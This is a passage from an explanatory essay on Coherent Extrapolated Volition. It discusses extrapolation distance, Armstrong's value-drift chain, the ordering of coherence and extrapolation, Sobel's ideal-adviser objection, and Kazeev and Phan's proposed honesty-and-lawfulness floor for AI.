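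It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with the person because they have no coherent utility function, or to give them your own favourite topping. It would also be wrong to give pepperoni to a vegetarian, even if they would like the taste best. So you can use enjoyment to help choose between toppings the person already finds acceptable, but not to override their other values.

If the prediction of what a person would want depends on who explains the problem and how, extrapolation has turned muddle into spread. The person no longer contradicts themselves, but they might now want any of several things. This is a small version of the worry about the order of arguments.

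The muddled wish about the banana is harder to handle. The pizza eater may be content with any slice until someone mentions another, but the banana person will complain whether or not they get a banana, so letting them choose would not solve the problem. The AI could try to predict what they would want once they understood the contradiction, or find out which complaint would be milder.

Arbital's short definition of CEV relies on what most extrapolated people would "predictably" want in common, rather than on the three named measures. "Predictably" roughly replaces spread, while "coherent" covers both a person's self-consistency and agreement between people. The 2004 paper treats these separately, as muddle and coherence. The difference matters in practice because someone may give up a circular preference when you point it out, but two people who disagree usually know it already.

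### Doing without a single endpoint

*Positive Alignment*, by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, is aimed at a messy collection of people and organisations with many different goals, and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Like Goertzel, the researchers write about attractors, but theirs are patterns of AI behaviour, and they expect different patterns to be good in different contexts. They want developers to build broadly adaptable models that communities can adjust to their own values, with many separate bodies sharing oversight. Nobody would then need to average over possible environments to find out what humanity as a whole wants.

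The paper cites studies of flourishing in several countries. They suggest that some patterns are universal, such as the importance of social connections and childhood experiences, and that some trade-offs depend on context. Such agreement might be enough for a few emergency measures, but probably not for a shared plan for the future. A world with many AIs and many authorities can also tolerate disagreements that would leave a single CEV-based AI with nothing to do. It would still need a way to settle conflicts between communities that want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

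## How far from present wishes may the extrapolation go?

Whether people's wishes agree may depend on how far the AI extrapolates them. Yudkowsky set different limits for people and for machines. Someone who wants to help a friend should extrapolate only a short distance, to wishes the friend would readily agree with. People are too bad at predicting each other to go further, and evolution has left them too eager to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If someone, say Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

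Yudkowsky did not want a powerful machine to follow the same rule. Suppose you give Fred a genie that warns him when a wish is dangerous, and Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back and obey. If the wish kills him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. A friend can defer to Fred fairly safely because a friend can only do so much for him, but deferring is much less safe for something that can grant any wish. The reasons for the human limit still apply to the machine, though, unless it predicts Fred far better than his friends do and has no urge to run his life.

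### Why go beyond what people would readily accept?

Yudkowsky's main reason for extrapolating far from present wishes is moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and Americans still remember when black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus. He wanted to extrapolate far enough to discover which of our own practices will horrify us later. His candidates include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages and buying mass-manufactured tools. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) similarly argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that moral progress would stop at the moment programmers wrote a fixed set of values into a self-improving AI.

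A short-distance extrapolation would miss much of this growth. Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks even a very good future is guaranteed to have something about it that horrifies us.

An extrapolated wish therefore counts for less the further it is from your present wishes. Your present decision carries some weight in your extrapolated volition, but your future self's predictable horror at that decision may outweigh it. Yudkowsky expected that people would eventually be wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, and that their direct votes could then replace the extrapolation.

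The AI also needs to know what counts as growing wiser, and Fred's idea of wisdom may change as he grows. This can become circular. Yudkowsky's example is that you can't ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. Redefining wisdom in the rounds described earlier avoids the circle because the first round starts from the present Fred, but each round adds to the distance. Even if each step were short enough for the new Fred to persuade the previous one in an afternoon, the tenth Fred might still make no sense to the first.

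### Advice from al-Qaeda

Yudkowsky argues for medium distance when he answers people who asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first says they would fail like other careless programmers and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. Then he imagines more capable programmers who have solved the technical problems. They keep all their usual beliefs but are afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some mistake they can't see.

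To find safeguards, these programmers ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would never do it. They need advice that is general enough to correct very deep errors, and that he would accept because he would want them to follow it too.

Yudkowsky asks himself the same question about them, and tries to follow his own advice. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself, and to include the whole world because he would never agree to include only Muslims. Only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, even against muddled opposition at short distance, because they would expect everyone to have seen the truth of Islam by then.

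Yudkowsky imagines that he and the terrorists would shrug at the question of long distance and let their medium-distance volitions decide. He could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want "a comprehensible reason", because otherwise he would find it hard to remember why he cared. Medium-distance volitions might have an understandable reason to trust more distant ones, just as a patient may have an understandable reason to trust a surgeon without being able to follow the operation.

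This argument shows that bitter enemies might agree on a distance, but not that predictions at that distance are accurate. The agreement also depends on nobody knowing the result, since a group that expected to lose at medium distance would have little reason to accept that distance. Yudkowsky says he would want many safeguards if the terrorists appointed a Last Judge, because they might be tempted to meddle if they discovered that everyone ends up an atheist.

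### Seven Armstrongs

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distrusted even his own extrapolated volition. *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), his post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how he might change if each version of him could choose the values of the next.

| Version | What he thinks | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1 | He should value other humans more | Becomes more altruistic |
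| Armstrong 2 | He should go further | Becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans, and cares more about animals |
| Armstrong 3 | Why value humans above animals? | Extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures |
| Armstrong 4 | Sentience is ill-defined and seems arbitrary | Extends it to all living things |
| Armstrong 5 | The line between living and non-living things is unclear too, as with viruses | Values all worthwhile things, including art and beauty |
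| Armstrong 6 | There may be art in everything | Values everything |
| Armstrong 7 | Animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks | Tries to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis |

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. In his view, an improved version of you may well act rightly and still choose bad values for the next version, and the danger grows over several rounds. He considers the reply that Armstrong 7's values deserve respect because they lie at the end of a path he wanted to follow, and answers that he must change the path now that he knows where it leads. He is also unimpressed that these values grew out of his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values. When the two sets of values conflict greatly, he wants his initial values to dominate.

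But an abolitionist in 1800 could have said the same about interracial marriage. One commenter was reminded of an 18th-century white man who opposes rights for black people because women would be next. The person at the start may be horrified whether the chain is moral growth or a series of mistakes, so we have to examine the steps to tell which it is.

Yudkowsky commented that he would show the sequence to the AI as an example of what CEV should not do. He imagined the young AI asking him to identify the "first forbidden transition" and state a general rule against it. He didn't supply a rule, and other commenters disagreed about which transition was the first forbidden one. One chose the first in the sequence, because "more altruism" doesn't specify a particular change. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons. A third pointed out that Armstrong 5's decision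 is circular, since valuing all worthwhile things only means valuing whatever is valuable, and hoped that a more intelligent Armstrong would notice.

Muehlhauser and Helm say that one advantage of extrapolation is that it may make our values simpler and more consistent by removing accidents of evolution and culture. The later versions of Armstrong do this, each removing a boundary that looks arbitrary, until he values everything, which is about as simple as values can be.

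### Understanding a conclusion and rejecting it

Yudkowsky's scale of distance has no place for a conclusion that someone fully understands and still rejects. His definition combines how easily a volition can be explained with how firm the steps leading to it are, and the two don't go together in Armstrong's chain. Armstrong explains his seventh version in a few lines, and most readers will understand it and dislike it. So it isn't at long distance, which Yudkowsky reserves for volitions the present person finds incomprehensible. It isn't at medium distance either, if Armstrong would still reject it after hearing every argument.

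Firmness is a better guide here. Armstrong 5's reasoning is circular, and Armstrong 4 concludes that, because sentience has no sharp boundary, he should stop using it as a boundary. Even small doubts add up over a long chain. If, for illustration, each of the six changes independently had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all six were sound would be 53%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. An AI that kept a separate score for firmness could therefore flag a problem even if every version of Armstrong approved of the next. But it would need a standard for what makes a step sound, which is very close to the general rule that Yudkowsky's imaginary AI asked for.

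One commenter suggested simulating an argument between the first and seventh versions, and accepting the seventh's values only if it convinced the first. Another asked how the AI would tell honest persuasion from hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation. If it couldn't, a skilled manipulator could make almost any conclusion look like a short-distance one.

Another proposal would forbid any change whose eventual consequences the present person would find objectionable. The commenter who raised it saw that a committed racist would then never accept non-racist values, and suggested allowing two or three changes instead, with the limit itself open to revision. Three changes would take Armstrong to version 4, who cares about all sentient creatures but not yet about rocks. But such a limit depends on what counts as one change, and a single large change could do more damage than ten small ones.

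Yudkowsky's rules on influence would also help, because an AI would need enormous agreement to do something as specific as destroying all life. But Armstrong 7 could phrase his wish as a warning not to let animals destroy the rocks, and distance weakens a warning more slowly than a command, as with the cheesecakes.

### Should agreement come before extrapolation?

A year later, Armstrong argued that distance also makes agreement harder. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014), he imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible. We could predict very little from their ideologies about whether they are polite or compassionate in daily life, but more about how they vote and which charities they support. If each had complete power to redesign the universe, ideology would be the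 best guide to what they would do, and nearly every paradise they created would be hell for the others.

Armstrong thought that extrapolating people towards "the people we wished we were" would give most weight to these distant ideals. He therefore proposed finding humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolating it afterwards. The order can matter a great deal, as the following invented figures for a population in 1800 show. They assume that a wish counts only if at least 80% of people share it.

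| Wish | Agree now | Agree after extrapolation | Agreement first | Extrapolation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End slavery | 50% | 95% | Dropped | Kept |
| Leave the neighbours in peace | 95% | 60% | Kept | Dropped |

Armstrong's order keeps the values people share now but may lose those they would come to share. It might still arrive at opposition to slavery if people already agreed on something more general, such as avoiding cruelty, and the AI extrapolated from that. But one commenter pointed out that social pressure makes people's behaviour converge much faster than their values. The Marxist and the libertarian may both be polite only because rudeness gets them into trouble, in which case there is no shared value to extrapolate.

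Yudkowsky replied that the AI would put its own expectations into its model of a fundamentalist's decision-making, so that the modelled person anticipated what would really happen after each possible action. It would not simply tell the person that God doesn't exist and model the angry response. He thought this would mostly remove abstract ideology, "except insofar as it would actually apply to particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios". A Marxist who could foresee daily life in their ideal state might give up the plan. But two people can foresee the same society accurately and disagree about whether it is good. When asked whether this had always been the plan or was a new patch, Yudkowsky said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly in 2004 and was still unsure how to balance people's verbal decisions against their urges.

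The rule in the 2004 paper lets the AI vary both distance and order. The AI would extrapolate until people's medium-distance wishes cohered and did not interfere with long-distance vetoes. If that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation before giving up. Yudkowsky doesn't say what the two orders are, so Armstrong's may or may not be one of them.

The rule assumes that extrapolating further can produce agreement, while Armstrong expected the opposite. Both could be right at different distances. Suppose agreement rises from 50% to 85% as people correct their factual mistakes, then falls to 40% as their ideals diverge. An AI that needed 80% agreement could find it near the peak, but would miss it if it checked only the shortest and longest distances. This would be a more practical reason to extrapolate a medium distance than the al-Qaeda argument, although nobody has shown that agreement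 follows such a curve.

### An adviser who looks down on you

Philosophers had raised a related worry before CEV existed. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued against the theory that what is good for you is whatever you would prefer if fully informed. Muehlhauser and Helm place CEV in the same family of theories. One of his objections is that an ideal adviser who had known a far better existence might judge your actual life not worth living, much as we might feel about our own future after an accident that caused severe brain damage.

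In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern dismisses this as an obvious anthropomorphism because it gives an idealised judge ordinary human feelings. The objection is less convincing against CEV, where the judge is an extrapolated human and might well keep some human habits of comparison.

Yudkowsky discussed the objection in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, another LessWrong post. He traced it to the way people judge gains and losses relative to their current position, typically weighing losses 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains. In an invented example, the adviser's life is worth 100, yours 40 and death 0. Your life is worth living, but an adviser who counted the drop of 60 as a loss, doubled it and treated death as neutral would score your life at −120, below death. Yudkowsky argued that judgements of this kind already lead to circular preferences, so the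 AI would have to convert them into judgements about outcomes anyway. The adviser would then have no reason to see your life as a loss.

Another commenter thought that the adviser would recommend raising you to its own level, since the AI must already have done this to create the adviser. But the AI might have only an abstract prediction of what a much wiser you would say, without knowing how to turn you into that person.

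A limit on distance would help with the part of Sobel's objection that depends on the adviser's superiority. An adviser only somewhat wiser than you has not known a life so far above yours, and your clear wish to live would count heavily against advice from a more distant one. The limit would not remove the bias, which could affect a less distant adviser too. "Your life is poor compared with mine" is also easy to understand, so testing whether the advice is easy to explain would not detect the problem.

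Sobel doubted that anyone can judge some lives without having lived them, or judge them fairly after living very different ones. Limiting the distance could make this problem worse, because an adviser who stays close to you has had fewer of the relevant experiences. Yudkowsky doubted that living a life always gives you the right verdict on it. He would love heroin if he were addicted to it, but he didn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He leaned towards asking how his current values would judge future experiences, which keeps the extrapolation closer to the present person.

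### Requirements that developers can check today

Kazeev and Phan (June 2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, avoid most of these problems by not extrapolating very far. They agree with Yudkowsky that AI should not simply follow people's present preferences. They point out, for example, that fewer than half of people surveyed in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. But they object that CEV defines the right answer as whatever humanity would want, so nobody can check that answer without solving the whole extrapolation.

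Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" instead. An AI should be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and it should adapt to different people's values only within those limits. Developers can test accuracy with forecasting scores, and they can test competence by checking whether a medical recommendation improves health or a business plan produces a working business. They can test honesty by checking whether the confidence an AI expresses matches its internal probabilities. For lawfulness, Kazeev and Phan suggest using measures of how predictably and impersonally authorities apply rules.

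Almost any set of goals requires accurate information and competent action, and CEV assumes both because it is defined by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Honesty and lawfulness are different, because an extrapolated humanity might reject them in some cases. If it approved of well-meant lies, an AI following CEV would tell them. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this regardless of the extrapolation's result. Their rule protects against a faulty extrapolation but gives up some benefit if the extrapolation is right.

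The larger sacrifice is moral growth. Kazeev and Phan say that their floor concerns means and not ends, so it does not specify what kind of future a superintelligence should work towards. An AI that meets the floor might also fail to recognise a wrong like slavery, since courts could apply a slave code quite predictably and the AI could describe it accurately and honestly. The paper does not treat every law as just or require an AI to carry out every lawful request, but an AI needs some moral standard beyond the four requirements to recognise that slavery is wrong.

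Yudkowsky distrusted listed principles, including his own. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be mistaken. Kazeev and Phan allow for mistakes by wanting developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge it. But the challengers will have present-day values, and a wrong that nearly all of them accept could remain until they outgrow it without the AI's help.
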